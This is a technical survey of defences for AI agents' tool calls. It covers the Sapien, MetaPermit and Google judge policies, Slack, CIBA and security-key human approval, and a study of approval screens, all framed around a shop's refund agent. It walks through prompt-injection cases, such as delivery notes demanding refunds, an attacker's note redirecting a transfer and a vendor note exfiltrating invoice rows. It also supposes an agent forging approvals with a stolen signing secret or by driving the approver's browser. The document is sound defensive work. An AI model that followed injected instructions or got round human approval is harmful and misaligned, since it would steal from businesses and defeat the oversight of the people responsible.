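In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present a system, developed mainly at Google, in which a language model writes a policy for each task before the agent starts work. This model receives only the user's request and the tools' documentation, so text in the delivery notes can't influence the policy.

The policy describes permitted sequences of tool calls. If Alice asked for a full refund on order 1182, the model might write something like this:

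```
get_order(order_id="1182")@order .
issue_refund(
    order_id="1182",
    amount=PREDICATE(is_order_total),
    destination=PREDICATE(is_original_card)
)
```

The dot means "followed by", and `@order` saves the result of the lookup. The two predicates are short Python functions that compare the proposed amount and card with that result. The assistant must therefore read the order first and can then refund only the order's total to the original card. If Alice asked only about the delivery date, the policy would contain no refund, and Sapien would deny the one requested in the delivery notes.

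Sapien tracks the agent's progress through the sequence. One refund completes the sequence, so a second fails. But each policy covers only one task, so the shop would still need its monthly total to stop ten separate tasks that each refund $90.

Some requests, such as "do the tasks on my to-do list", can't be turned into a complete policy in advance. In this case, Sapien lets the agent fetch the list and generates the rest of the policy from its contents. Anyone who can edit the list can influence that part of the policy, which Tiffany and colleagues accept because the user has delegated the instructions to the list. A policy can also ask a language model a narrow yes-or-no question, such as whether an email faithfully summarizes a document. A wrong "yes" removes only that restriction, and the fixed rules on tools and recipients still apply.

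The evaluation used two benchmarks. AgentDojo has 97 short tasks in simulated workplaces, a bank and a travel service, and the researchers paired these with attacker goals to get 949 attack cases. Toolathlon has 108 longer tasks with more than 600 tools. It has no attacks of its own, so the researchers wrote 212. They assumed in every case that the attacker already controlled the agent and could fool any model that read untrusted text. An attack counted as blocked only if the policy permitted no sequence of calls that would achieve its goal. For comparison, they had a model write a list of permitted tools for each task:

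| Benchmark | Blocked by a list of tools | Blocked by Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, range over four models | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.4% | 64.6% |

A list of allowed tools works fairly well on AgentDojo because many of its attacks need a tool the task doesn't. The Toolathlon attacks mostly misuse tools the task requires, as a thief would misuse issue_refund. On each benchmark, more than 80% of the attacks that got past Sapien depended on the meaning of the content, such as false statements in a file the agent was supposed to write. Comparing amounts or recipients would not catch these attacks.

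The restrictions made the agents only slightly less useful. On AgentDojo they completed between one and five fewer of the 97 tasks than agents without a policy, and on Toolathlon the success rate stayed within 4% of the rate without a policy. When a task failed, the policy was often based on a wrong assumption about the data. One policy required the name "London Luxury Hotel" from the user's request, while the hotel was listed in the database as "London Luxury".

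In the same experiment, agents on Toolathlon resolved 84% of blocked actions within one retry. On AgentDojo, only 17 of 54 denials were followed by an allowed call. In most of the other cases, the policy had blocked a change that the task required, and an explanation couldn't help the agent because there was no other way to make the change.

The main drawback is the delay before work starts. Writing the policy took 43 to 100 seconds per AgentDojo task, depending on the model, and 148 seconds on average for Toolathlon. Filling in a postponed part took another 74 to 196 seconds. The fixed checks on each call then took less than a millisecond, not counting the overhead of intercepting the call. An average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds with Sapien and 548 without a policy, so the delay matters less when the task is long. A customer in a live chat would probably leave before the policy was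 ready. The support agent also needs Sapien less, since Tiffany and colleagues consider prewritten rules suitable for single-purpose agents.

### MetaPermit: fixed rules applied to a model's answers

Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPermit*, keep the rules the same for every task. A model answers five questions about each proposed call, choosing from a fixed set of values, and an ordered list of rules turns the answers into "allow" or "deny". The researchers, several of whom work at Huawei, give the example of a user who asks her agent to return a $1,500 overpayment to Bob. The transaction list contains a note from an attacker, Eve, telling the agent to send the money to her. The two possible transfers differ in only one answer:

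| Question | Transfer to Bob | Transfer to Eve |
|---|---|---|
| Does the user want an action? | true | true |
| Is the goal clear? | clear | clear |
| How risky is the action? | high | high |
| Does the tool serve the goal? | direct | direct |
| Do the arguments fit the request? | aligned | misaligned |
| **Verdict** | **allow** | **deny** |

One rule denies any call whose arguments don't fit the request, and a default rule denies any call that matches no other rule. The five questions have 96 possible combinations of answers, so an auditor could check the verdict for every combination.

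Ma and colleagues tested the system on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, which adds 60 more open-ended tasks. They used five standard styles of prompt injection, for a total of 7,545 attack cases on each of two models:

| | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, no defense | 26.49% | 62.37% |
| Qwen3-235B with MetaPermit | 0% | 50.13% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, no defense | 2.85% | 62.77% |
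| MiniMax-M2.7 with MetaPermit | 0.08% | 53.92% |

The 0.08% comes from six cases in which the attacker's text appeared in the model's reasoning but the agent made no malicious call. MetaPermit also completed more tasks than two earlier defenses, CaMeL and IPIGuard, which failed almost every AgentDyn task.

The averages obscure large losses on AgentDyn, where task completion with Qwen3-235B fell from 45% to 9% for shopping and from 69% to 19% for GitHub. Ma and colleagues derived the five questions from AgentDojo's tasks, where the loss was much smaller, so AgentDyn better indicates how the questions would work in new situations. A shop with similar results would block most legitimate work along with the fraudulent refunds.

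MetaPermit's verdicts also vary. The researchers sent each of 50 authorization queries to MiniMax-M2.7 twenty times with identical inputs. MetaPermit returned the same verdict all twenty times for 42% of the queries, compared with 32% when the model gave the verdict directly. The paper describes this as 31% more consistent, but 58% of the queries still received both "allow" and "deny". The five answers behind each verdict stayed identical for only 6% of the queries, so the fixed rules removed some of the variation but not all of it.

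Splitting the decision into five questions seems to make manipulation harder. In a further test, the researchers gave the model 95 malicious calls along with an injected text that revealed the rules and listed the answers that would get the call allowed. The injection changed the risk rating to a permissive value in 17% of the calls, but MetaPermit allowed none of them. According to the paper, retrieved text can't affect the answers on whether the user wants an action and whether the goal is clear, but these also changed, in about 2% and 1% of the calls. The isolation may be incomplete, since the same model produces all five answers together and receives the earlier tool results, or the changes may be ordinary variation.

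MetaPermit needs a model call before every tool call. The main results don't include the added delay, but Ma and colleagues list lower delay and cost as goals for future work.

### Google's semantic governance policies

Google has a product in preview that relies entirely on a model to approve or deny tool calls. Google Cloud's *Overview* explains that a gateway intercepts the response from the agent's model and sends any proposed tool call to a second model, the judge. The judge also receives the user's request, the chat history, the list of tools, and the operator's rules, which are written in plain English. It checks whether the call fits the request and complies with the rules. If the call fails either check, the gateway replaces it with a denial and an explanation.

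One of Google's sample rules forbids automatic refunds above $75, so the judge should reject a refund on an $89 order. The judge can only return "allow" or "deny", so sending the $400 refund to a support lead would require a workaround, as it would with Arcade's hooks.

Google Cloud advises operators to state exact limits, because a judge handles "$50" better than "reasonable", and to use the same words as the tools' descriptions. But in one of its examples, the judge relies on a user's own claim of approval, which a shop should avoid. The rule forbids marketing campaigns without a manager's approval, and the user writes that a vice president has approved the $50,000 budget. The judge allows the campaign because the approval now appears in the conversation. A customer could exploit the same weakness by falsely claiming that a support lead had approved his refund.

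Another of Google's sample rules limits account credits to $50 per interaction. To apply it to several small credits, the judge would have to find them in the chat history and add them up correctly. A database adds them up more reliably and can carry the total over to the next chat.

The engine also can't evaluate streamed responses, which arrive piece by piece as the model writes them. Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* says that a streamed call returns either an error or no verdict, and tells operators to turn streaming off. Customers in a live chat would then have to wait for each reply to be complete before seeing it. A wrong path in the gateway's settings can leave calls without a verdict too. Testing with a refund that the policy forbids would reveal this.

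Google's guides don't include an accuracy rate or delay for the judge, but operators can measure each request's delay by turning on tracing. A sample log entry for one refund shows 1,859 tokens, the units of text that models process and vendors usually charge for. Nearly all of them are input, so the cost probably rises as the chat gets longer.

### Fixed rules or a model's judgment

The three designs put the model's judgment in different places:

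| System | When a model judges | What makes the final decision | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sapien | once before the task, plus occasional narrow questions | the policy written for the task | 43–148 s at the start on average, under 1 ms per fixed check |
| MetaPermit | before every tool call | fixed rules | one model call, no figure in the main results |
| Google | after every response that proposes a tool call | the model | one model call, no published figure |

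The attack results don't show which system is safest. Tiffany and colleagues assumed that every attacker had already taken over the agent, so an agent without a policy would have blocked nothing. Ma and colleagues ran real injections, and MiniMax-M2.7 resisted about 97% of them without any defense. MetaPermit's 0% and Sapien's 5 to 7% on AgentDojo therefore measure different things, and Google has published no comparable results.

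Kaptein and colleagues insist that a policy must always give the same answer to the same input. Otherwise an auditor who repeats a check can't confirm the logged decision, and two customers with identical claims may get different answers. Text in a delivery note also can't change the result of a fixed rule that checks whether 400 is more than 100. But someone has to write fixed rules in advance, and Tiffany and colleagues point out that a fixed rule for a general assistant must either permit payments, which risks theft during unrelated tasks, or forbid them, which blocks legitimate refunds.

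The best argument for using a model is that it can handle requests nobody anticipated. Google's refund examples don't support this well, because a policy engine can compare an amount with $75 in microseconds and always get the same result. Help Net Security's *Google’s semantic governance policies can block an AI agent’s tool call* has a more convincing example, in which a finance team forbids its agent to send unreleased quarterly results outside the company. Recognizing those results in an email requires some understanding of the text, and a list of forbidden words would miss a paraphrase.

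The two approaches can be combined, provided the log records which part came from the model. Kaptein and colleagues would treat a model's assessment as a step in the agent's history, which a fixed rule can then use. MetaPermit comes close to this, since an auditor can apply its rules to the five logged answers and reproduce the verdict, but can't tell whether the answers were right. Sapien's policy stays fixed during a task, which makes most decisions within that task reproducible, but the same request might produce a different policy another time.

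For refunds, the shop should check the fixed limits first and use a language model as a judge only to add restrictions. A judge that misreads the delivery notes could then block a good refund or fail to stop a bad one below $100, but it could never approve a $5,000 refund. If the shop built its own judge, it could send doubtful calls to a support lead instead of denying them, so mistaken objections would do less harm.

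Deepti Sehrawat, a Google engineer quoted by Help Net Security, warns that the judge's verdicts "may vary". She recommends reviewing them in dry-run mode before enforcing them, and using the policies alongside other controls. Dry-run mode logs each verdict but blocks nothing, so the shop's fixed limits have to stay active during the trial. Judging each refund only once would hide much of the variation that Ma and colleagues found, so the shop should send the same saved refunds to the judge several times and count how often the verdict changes.

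## Human approval through chat tools

A chat tool such as Slack is a convenient way to reach the support lead, who probably already has it open. Slack only carries the question and her answer. The shop's own server has to store the $400 refund request, check that the person who answered is allowed to approve it, and start the payment.

### From tool call to button press

When the policy engine returns "requires-approval" for order 1182, the enforcement point stores the call before it contacts anyone:

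```json
{
  "approval_id": "apr-3391",
  "call_id": "call-7f20",
  "status": "pending",
  "tool": "issue_refund",
  "arguments": {
    "order_id": "1182",
    "amount": 400,
    "destination": "card-5519"
  },
  "approvers": ["U07LEAD1", "U07LEAD2"],
  "expires_at": "2026-10-07T14:35:00Z"
}
```

The server then posts a message to the leads' channel with the order, the amount, the card and two buttons, "Approve" and "Refuse". The server gives each button a hidden value, in this case `apr-3391`. When a lead presses "Approve", Slack sends an HTTP POST to an address the shop has registered. According to Slack's *block_actions payload*, the request identifies the user, the workspace, the channel and the message, and includes the button's value, which the server uses to find the stored call.

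The server first has to check Slack's signature, which works like the webhook signatures described earlier. The steps in Slack's guide are:

1. Take the request body exactly as it arrived, before parsing it.
2. Read the timestamp from its header, and reject the request if it differs from the server's clock by more than five minutes.
3. Join the version number `v0`, the timestamp and the body with colons.
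4. Compute an HMAC-SHA256 of the result with the app's signing secret, and put `v0=` in front.
5. Compare this with the signature in the header, using a comparison function made for the purpose.

A common mistake is to let a web framework parse the request body before checking the signature. If the server then rebuilds the text with a slightly different encoding, the signatures won't match, and the server will reject genuine approvals.

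A valid signature shows that Slack sent the request, but not that a support lead pressed the button, since an intern who can see the channel can press it too. Agno is a framework that posts such cards, and its *Human-in-the-Loop* documentation warns that the buttons "are not an admin-role authorization system". The shop's server must therefore check whether the Slack user ID is in the stored list of approvers. If it is and the request hasn't expired, the server changes the status from "pending" to "approved", and the harness runs the stored call once.

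### Three seconds to reply

Slack requires a reply with status 200 within three seconds, or the approver sees an error message. A payment can take longer than that, so the server should reply before making it. Slack even recommends replying before fetching anything from a database.

That order is risky for a refund. If the server replies and then crashes before saving the lead's decision, she believes she approved the refund, but nothing happens. Agno's *Slack Interactions* describes a similar problem. A restart at the wrong moment can lose work, because Agno processes button presses in the background of the running program and ignores repeated deliveries from Slack. The shop's server should save the decision with one quick database write, then reply, then pay. If the write fails, the lead sees an error and can press the button again.

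The server should also replace the buttons with a line such as "Approved by Dana, 14:12", so that a second lead doesn't waste time on the request. Slack includes a temporary address, `response_url`, with each button press. The server can send up to five messages there within 30 minutes, and one of them can replace the original card. If the request expires before anyone presses a button, the server won't have this address and has to remove the buttons with Slack's ordinary method for editing messages.

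### Pausing without losing the agent's work

The support lead may be in a meeting until four o'clock. If the harness keeps the conversation and the pending refund only in memory while it waits, a software update at three will erase both. The harness has to save its state, stop, and resume when the answer arrives.

Agent libraries can do part of this. Agno requires a database for paused runs. The SDK described in OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* pauses the run, returns the pending approvals and later resumes from the same state. If the refund tool belongs to a second agent that the support agent uses as a tool, the approval request still appears on the main run, so the shop only needs to save and resume that run.

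A durable workflow engine takes over more of the work. It records each completed step in storage, and after a crash it continues from the last recorded one. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes a function, `waitForApproval`, that can pause a workflow for months without keeping an agent running. The shop could use it like this:

```ts
const approval = await this.waitForApproval(step, {
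  timeout: "30 minutes",
});

if (!approval) {
  throw new Error("No support lead answered in time");
}
```

Cloudflare's example of timeout handling checks for an empty result, but the basic example on the same page doesn't. The basic example waits up to seven days for approval of an expense and then processes it. If the function does return an empty result after a timeout, as the timeout example implies, code copied from the basic example would pay expenses that nobody had approved.

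Cloudflare's sample method for approving a request also takes the approver's name as an argument, so whoever calls the method can supply any name. The shop should set this argument from the user ID in Slack's signed request.

Temporal, another workflow engine, delivers the decision through a Signal, a message that an outside program sends to a running workflow. In Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent*, the waiting workflow uses no computing resources, and its timer survives a restart. The workflow accepts a decision only if the request identifier in the Signal matches the one it is waiting for, so if a lead answers an old card after the agent has moved on to another refund, the workflow ignores her answer.

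n8n, a tool for building automated workflows in a visual editor, puts a review step between the agent and a tool. n8n's *Human-in-the-loop for tools* lists nine channels for the request, including Slack, Microsoft Teams, WhatsApp and email. The customer can talk to the agent in one channel while the lead answers in another. The review applies to every call to the tool, so a $60 refund would also go to a lead. The shop could avoid this by giving the agent two tools, one without review that rejects any amount above $100, and one with review for larger refunds.

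When the approval arrives, the harness should run the stored call directly. If the model generates the refund call again, the amount might differ from the one the lead approved. The customer has probably closed the chat by then, so the workflow needs to end by emailing him the result.

### Expiry and reassignment

A refund awaiting approval needs a time limit, because the order can change while it waits. The right limit depends on how quickly someone has to act. Temporal's example waits five minutes by default, which suits an operator watching a screen, while Cloudflare's seven-day limit suits an expense claim. Thirty minutes is a long wait for a customer in a live chat.

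The server has to check the time limit when someone presses the button. Slack leaves old cards in the channel with working buttons, and a lead who scrolls back the next morning can still press "Approve". The server should reject her approval and tell her that the request has expired.

The shop can remind the lead about a request or reassign it before it expires. Cloudflare's sample code schedules a reminder after 4 hours and an escalation to a manager after 24. Each scheduled function first checks whether the workflow is still waiting, so that nobody gets a reminder about a finished request. The functions only write to the log, so the developer has to add the message itself.

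At the shop, the server could remind the first lead after 10 minutes and send the card to a second lead after 20. If both then answer at almost the same time, the server accepts whichever answer changes the status from "pending" first and shows the other lead the result. If the shop reassigns the request because the first lead knows the customer personally, it also has to remove that lead from the stored list of approvers, or the button on her old card will still work.

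Reassigning a request shouldn't automatically extend its deadline. If each new approver got another 30 minutes, the request could stay open all day, and the last approver would be using an order record from that morning.

### Editing before approval

A lead may agree that the customer deserves a refund but think $400 is too much. She could refuse and explain why, but then the agent would have to propose a new refund and she would have to answer twice.

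In *I gave my AI agent a boss*, Yamashita describes Aegis, a Slack approval system whose "Edit & Approve" button opens a form with the agent's arguments as editable text. In the demonstration, a reviewer reduces a refund from $1,200 to $800 and approves it. To open the form, the server needs `trigger_id`, a single-use code that comes with the button press and expires after three seconds, so the server can't do a slow order lookup first.

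An edited refund is a new tool call, so the policy engine should check it again. If the lead accidentally types 4000 instead of 350, the shop's $1,000 limit must still apply. A form containing all the arguments also lets her change the destination, which the shop's policy doesn't allow any lead to do. It would be safer to let her only lower the amount.

Slack sends the form's submission as a separate signed request. The server has to check the signature, the approver and the expiry time again, then store the new amount with the approval. It should keep the original amount too, so that an auditor can see who changed it. The harness also has to pass the model the $350 that the lead approved, or the agent may promise the customer the $400 it originally proposed.

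### What the agent learns from a refusal

If the lead refuses, the harness drops the stored call and returns the refusal to the model as the tool result. Agno's Slack cards can ask the reviewer for a reason and pass it to the agent "so it can adjust" (Esoofally, 2026, *Clear every pending approval without leaving Slack*). If the lead writes "needs a photo of the damage first", the agent can ask the customer for one.

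The result should distinguish a refusal from a request that expired:

| What happened | What the model receives | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| The lead refused | refused, with her reason | explain the decision or ask for what is missing |
| Nobody answered | expired, no decision | apologize and offer to ask again |
| Slack was unavailable | error, no decision | say that a colleague will follow up |

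An agent may propose the same refund again after a refusal. The new call has a new identifier, so the server would post another card, and a persistent customer could keep the agent asking until a tired lead approved it. The server should compare each new request with recent refusals. It can reject identical requests automatically, or show the earlier refusal on the card if the customer has supplied new evidence.

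n8n advises operators to describe the review in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation. The prompt should name the tools that need approval and explain how to respond to a denial. This makes the conversation smoother, but n8n enforces the review in the workflow, so the refund waits even if the model ignores every word of the prompt.

### When only the prompt requires approval

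Aegis is an MCP server with three tools, `request_approval`, `check_approval` and `wait_for_approval`. The demonstration agent's system prompt instructs it to call `request_approval` before any refund, deletion or external message, and then to wait for an answer. Yamashita writes that the only thing that makes the agent "safe" is "a system prompt and the MCP tools".

The approval tools and the refund tool have no technical connection. The agent calls `request_approval` with a description of the refund and, if all goes well, later calls the refund tool with the same values. Software doesn't enforce the link between the two calls, so the result depends on the model's behavior:

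| What the model does | Approval required by the prompt | Approval required by the harness |
|---|---|---|
| Forgets to ask | the refund runs | the harness holds the refund |
| Asks about $40, then calls the tool with $400 | $400 goes out | the card shows $400 |
| Gets a refusal and calls the tool anyway | the refund runs | the harness holds the new call |
| Ignores the lead's edited amount | the original amount goes out | the harness pays the edited amount |

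In Aegis, the model also rates the risk of each action, and Aegis automatically approves actions with a low rating and a small enough amount. A prompt injection could make the model choose a low rating or not ask for approval. The model could also lose the instruction to ask, as Summer Yue's agent apparently did.

Yamashita built Aegis for a Slack contest. Any agent that supports MCP can use it without changes to the agent's harness. A gateway that holds the payment credential would keep most of that convenience and also enforce the approval.

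Requiring human approval can take little code. In Agno's *Confirm a Destructive Tool in Slack*, which uses a subscription service as its example, the developer marks the cancellation tool with `requires_confirmation=True`, and the framework pauses every call to it. The developer also instructs the agent not to ask for confirmation in the chat, because the framework creates a confirmation card. If the model asks anyway, the user has to confirm twice, but the subscription stays active until someone presses the button on the card.

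### Tying the approval to the refund

Even when the harness holds the call, the lead can approve the wrong thing if her card doesn't match that call. The server should therefore build the card from the stored arguments. In n8n, the variable `$tool.parameters` inserts the values the model wrote for the call. The server can add facts from the order record, such as the order total and purchase date.

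The agent's own summary is less reliable. A model that has accepted a customer's false story may write "refund for cracked tank, replacement already returned", and the lead may take this for a fact that the shop has checked. Aegis displays the exact arguments submitted for approval but adds a summary by a second model, because Yamashita found that reviewers need more than raw data. A fixed template can also turn the data into plain language:

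```
Refund $400.00 on order 1182
To: card-5519 (the card that paid)
Order total: $400.00
Earlier refunds on this order: none

Customer's claim, not verified:
"Coffee machine arrived with a cracked tank"
```

The last lines come from the conversation, so the server should label them and remove any formatting. Otherwise, a customer could write text that looks like another line of the template, such as "Fraud check: passed".

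The approval must cover exactly the arguments shown on the chat card. Studies have found cases where the action that ran was not the one approved. At the shop, the harness takes the order, amount and payment card from the record `apr-3391` and accepts no new values from the model after the approval. If any value has to change, the server cancels the request and posts a new chat card.

Each approval should also expire and work only once, so that an agent that makes a mistake can't pay the customer twice. The stored expiry time enforces the time limit, and the database operation from the webhook section prevents reuse.

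Finally, the agent must not be able to answer for the lead. It shouldn't have a tool for approving requests, but it may have other ways to approve them. Slack and Agno both tell developers to store the signing secret in an environment variable. If the agent has a shell tool and runs on the same server as the approval code, it can probably read that variable and forge a button press with a valid signature. The approval server should run separately, with secrets and a database that the agent can't reach.

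A separate server doesn't help if an agent can operate the lead's own computer. An assistant that controls her browser could open Slack and press "Approve", and Slack would send the same signed request it sends when she presses it herself. Tech Times' *YubiKey 5.8 Ships Hardware-Backed Authorization for AI Agent Workflows* describes the general problem that a login establishes who the user is at the start of a session, but an agent with her permissions can then take hundreds of actions without further proof that she wants them.

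### Sending the request to the lead's phone

One solution is to get the approval on a different device. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) defines a standard way to do this, usually known as CIBA. It extends OpenID Connect, which many websites use for login, and was designed for situations such as when a bank teller needs customers to confirm their identity on their own phones.

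For the $400 refund, it works like this:

1. The enforcement point sends a request to the shop's identity provider, the service that manages its employees' logins, and names the support lead.
2. The provider replies at once with a random identifier, `auth_req_id`, and the number of seconds until it expires.
3. The provider sends a notification to the lead's phone. She proves her identity there, reads the request and approves or refuses it.
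4. The enforcement point uses the identifier to collect the result. If she approved, it receives an access token. If not, it receives an error.

The enforcement point can poll for the result, by default no more than once every five seconds, or the provider can send a callback when the result is ready. The callback can also deliver the token itself. The error `access_denied` means the lead refused, and `expired_token` means time ran out, so the agent can give the customer the right explanation. An identifier stops working once the enforcement point has exchanged it for a token.

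An agent that controls the lead's browser can't press a button on her phone. The identity provider also checks her identity for this request, while Slack relies on a login that may be weeks old. However, the enforcement point has to send the request itself, because an agent that could choose whom to ask could name an accomplice.

An attacker who knows the lead's email address might also flood her phone with requests until she approves one. CIBA offers an optional secret code that the user must supply before the provider contacts her phone. It doesn't suit the shop, because the enforcement point isn't allowed to store the code and would have to ask the lead for it every time. Restricting which programs can send requests is more practical.

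In practice, CIBA also requires a quick answer. Auth0's *User authorization with CIBA* gives a maximum of 300 seconds, and Ping Identity's *PingOne Platform APIs* gives the same maximum and a default of 120 seconds. A lead in an hour-long meeting would miss the request. The shop could combine the two methods by posting a Slack card that stays open for 30 minutes and starting the CIBA request only when she presses "Approve". She would then have her phone ready, but she would have to confirm every refund twice.

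Auth0's *Asynchronous authorization* applies CIBA to agents. It recommends sending notifications to an enrolled phone rather than by email, which is more vulnerable to phishing. Email is also a worse choice here because the lead may open the link in the same browser that the agent controls.

### Putting the refund's terms in the token

With CIBA alone, the lead may see very little about the refund. The standard includes a short "binding message", which a bank customer could compare on the teller's screen and his own phone. Auth0 limits this message to 64 characters and Ping Identity to 8, which is enough for a code such as `W4SCT` but not for an amount, an order and a card.

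Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, also known as RFC 9396, add a field named `authorization_details` for the exact terms. Their main example is a payment of €123.50 to a named merchant and account. The shop could define its own type for refunds:

```json
{
  "authorization_details": [
    {
      "type": "order_refund",
      "actions": ["refund"],
      "identifier": "1182",
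      "amount": {
        "currency": "USD",
        "value": "400.00"
      },
      "destination": "card-5519"
    }
  ]
}
```

The enforcement point sends this with the CIBA request, and the lead's phone displays it. After she approves, the identity provider issues a token associated with the same details. The payment service can then compare them with the refund request it receives. If a bug in the harness changes the amount to $4,000, the payment service refuses the request because the token covers $400.

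When the lead approves through a Slack button, only the shop's own server has a record of what was approved, so the payment service has to trust that server. Detailed authorization lets the payment service check the terms itself, if it supports this. A shop that uses an outside payment company may not be able to add the check there, but it could put a small service of its own in front of the payment company to do the check and hold the payment credential.

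The standard doesn't define a general way to compare two sets of details, because their meaning depends on the type. The shop has to write the rule that the order, amount, currency and destination must all match. The standard also doesn't make the token single-use. CIBA prevents the enforcement point from redeeming `auth_req_id` twice, but the resulting token might still work for several identical refunds until it expires, so the payment service should record which approvals it has already used.

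Auth0 makes the details optional. If the shop leaves them out, the lead gets a generic prompt and may approve a refund without seeing its amount.

### Passkeys and security keys

A passkey is a pair of cryptographic keys that replaces a password. The private key stays on the user's phone, computer or security key, and signs a challenge from the website when the user unlocks it. The signature works only for the real website, so a fake login page can't use it. A security key such as the YubiKey is a small device that the user plugs in or holds against a phone, then touches.

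IBM, Auth0 and Yubico have combined passkeys with the two standards above. IBM's agent proposes an action, and a policy engine decides whether it needs approval. If it does, Auth0 sends the responsible person a CIBA request detailing the action, such as "Approve $500,000 transfer to Vendor X." For the riskiest actions, that person must also touch their YubiKey. Kaul, a partner at IBM Consulting, suggests requiring approval for large transfers, payments to new recipients, access to highly sensitive documents and changes to critical systems.

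According to Kaul, the touch proves that the approver is physically present, prevents anyone from replaying the approval, and ties it to a verified identity. Proof of presence is the most useful of these against agents, because software can't touch a key. The tie to an identity depends on how the shop issues its keys. A colleague who borrowed the lead's key and knew its PIN could approve a refund in her name. The companies offer no measurements of how the design performs.

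An ordinary passkey signature also doesn't contain the refund's terms. The passkey signs a random challenge, which shows that the lead responded but not what she agreed to, so the server has to record which refund the challenge belonged to. Yubico's firmware version 5.8, released in July 2026, is meant to let the key sign the approved data itself. Yubico's announcement describes support for the relevant web standard as a preview, although Tech Times presents the capability as finished. Even with this feature, if malicious software on the lead's computer showed her $40 while sending $400 to the key, she would sign for the larger amount when she touched it, because a YubiKey has no screen to show her what she is signing.

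Biometric Update's *Hypr and Proof bring human authorization controls to AI agent workflows* describes two similar commercial products. Hypr's gateway keeps the tools' credentials and asks a human supervisor to approve sensitive operations with a passkey. In Proof's system, x401, the receiving website requests evidence of approval, the agent shows the action to its user, and a protected key signs the terms the user accepts. An agent could describe the action misleadingly, but the website can refuse any action that differs from the signed terms.

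The stronger methods give the shop better evidence but require more from the lead:

| Method | What it adds | What the lead has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Slack button | a record of which Slack account answered | press a button |
| CIBA | a separate device and a new identity check | enroll a phone, unlock it and answer within minutes |
| CIBA with RFC 9396 | terms that the payment service can check | the same, and read the details on a small screen |
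| Security key | proof that someone touched a particular key | carry the key, touch it and perhaps enter a PIN |

If she loses her phone or key, she also can't approve anything until the shop replaces it, so she needs a spare or a colleague who can take over. None of these methods helps her notice a bad refund.

For refunds of up to $1,000, a Slack button is probably enough if the server checks the approver and the harness runs only the stored call. These refunds can go only to the card used for the order, which limits what someone could gain by forging an approval. If the shop later let leads approve refunds to other accounts, a thief could collect the money, and confirming each approval with a phone or security key would be worth the extra minute.

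## How well people judge approval requests

A signed button press proves that a support lead approved the $400 refund, but she may not have noticed that the customer had already been refunded. Several studies from 2026 examine how often people approve requests they should refuse, and whether a better message helps.

### Four versions of the approval screen

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested requests that can look harmless on their own. In their main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only summary totals. A prompt injection in a vendor's note makes the agent copy raw invoice rows into report.csv, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The user has permitted both the tool and the recipient, and the file name is ordinary. The request is wrong only because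 of the file's contents, which a normal approval prompt doesn't show.

A refund request can have the same kind of problem. "Refund $400 on order 1182" looks identical whether or not another employee has already refunded the order by phone.

The researchers recruited 80 volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four screens:

- **Conventional prompt:** a short description of the action.
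- **Exact arguments:** the description plus the values the tool would receive.
- **Full log:** the arguments, the user's original restriction, and every earlier event in order of time.
- **Consequence summary:** the same facts as the full log, but rearranged. The user's restriction comes first, in the original words. Above the buttons, a short statement explains that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor. The reviewer can open the log entries behind the statement, but the screen doesn't say whether the action breaks the restriction.

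Each participant decided on 12 requests, six that broke the user's restrictions and six that were harmless. This gave 960 decisions in total:

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
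| Consequence summary | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Participants approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests with the conventional prompt and 29 with the consequence summary. Adding information accounted for 27 of the 37 fewer approvals, and rearranging it accounted for the other 10. This makes sense, because even a careful reader can't detect a violation if the screen leaves out both the restriction and the origin of the file. Hossain and colleagues added the restriction and the log in the same step, so we can't tell from the experiment which of them helped more.

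The information also made reviewing harder. Participants rated their workload at 27.3 out of 100 with the conventional prompt, 44.3 with the log and 43.0 with the summary. Reviewers decided about five seconds faster with the summary than with the log, but they still had to read the evidence.

### Why the summary's benefit is uncertain

Participants approved 39 unsafe requests with the log and 29 with the summary. A few trusting people in one group could produce much of this difference, because only 20 people used each screen and one person could approve all six of the unsafe requests he saw. The difference would be fairly informative if the 240 decisions had come from 240 unrelated people.

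In a statistical model that accounts for this and for differences in difficulty between scenarios, the summary reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The summary could therefore prevent more than half of the remaining mistakes, make no difference, or do slight harm. The improvement in comprehension over the log is uncertain for the same reason.

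The summary also didn't help when a violation depended on several earlier steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 of these unsafe requests with each screen. One sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files. But the number of decisions is small, and the researchers didn't preregister their analyses.

The volunteers also differed from people who approve requests for a living. They were unpaid and worked for about 20 minutes on invented cases, half of which were unsafe. Real approvers see far fewer bad requests. Suppose the support leads review 1,000 refunds, of which 10 are fraudulent. If the study's rates applied, moving from the conventional prompt to the summary would stop about three more fraudulent refunds, but the leads would also refuse about 58 more honest ones. The real numbers would probably differ, because the drop in approvals of harmless requests, from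 110 to 103 out of 120, could be chance, and people who rarely see a bad request may stop looking for one. The shop should still count the honest customers it turns away when it changes the message.

### The monitor behind the summary

Participants saw correct summaries, but in practice a program has to work out what the agent has done, and it may make mistakes. The monitor that Hossain and colleagues built records the agent's tool calls and ignores the agent's description of them. When the agent writes a file, the monitor links it to all the data the agent used as input. The link from report.csv to the raw invoice rows remains even if the agent copies the file. Before an important action, the monitor compares the action's overall effect with the user's restriction and returns "allowed", "violation" or, if the records are incomplete, "unknown".

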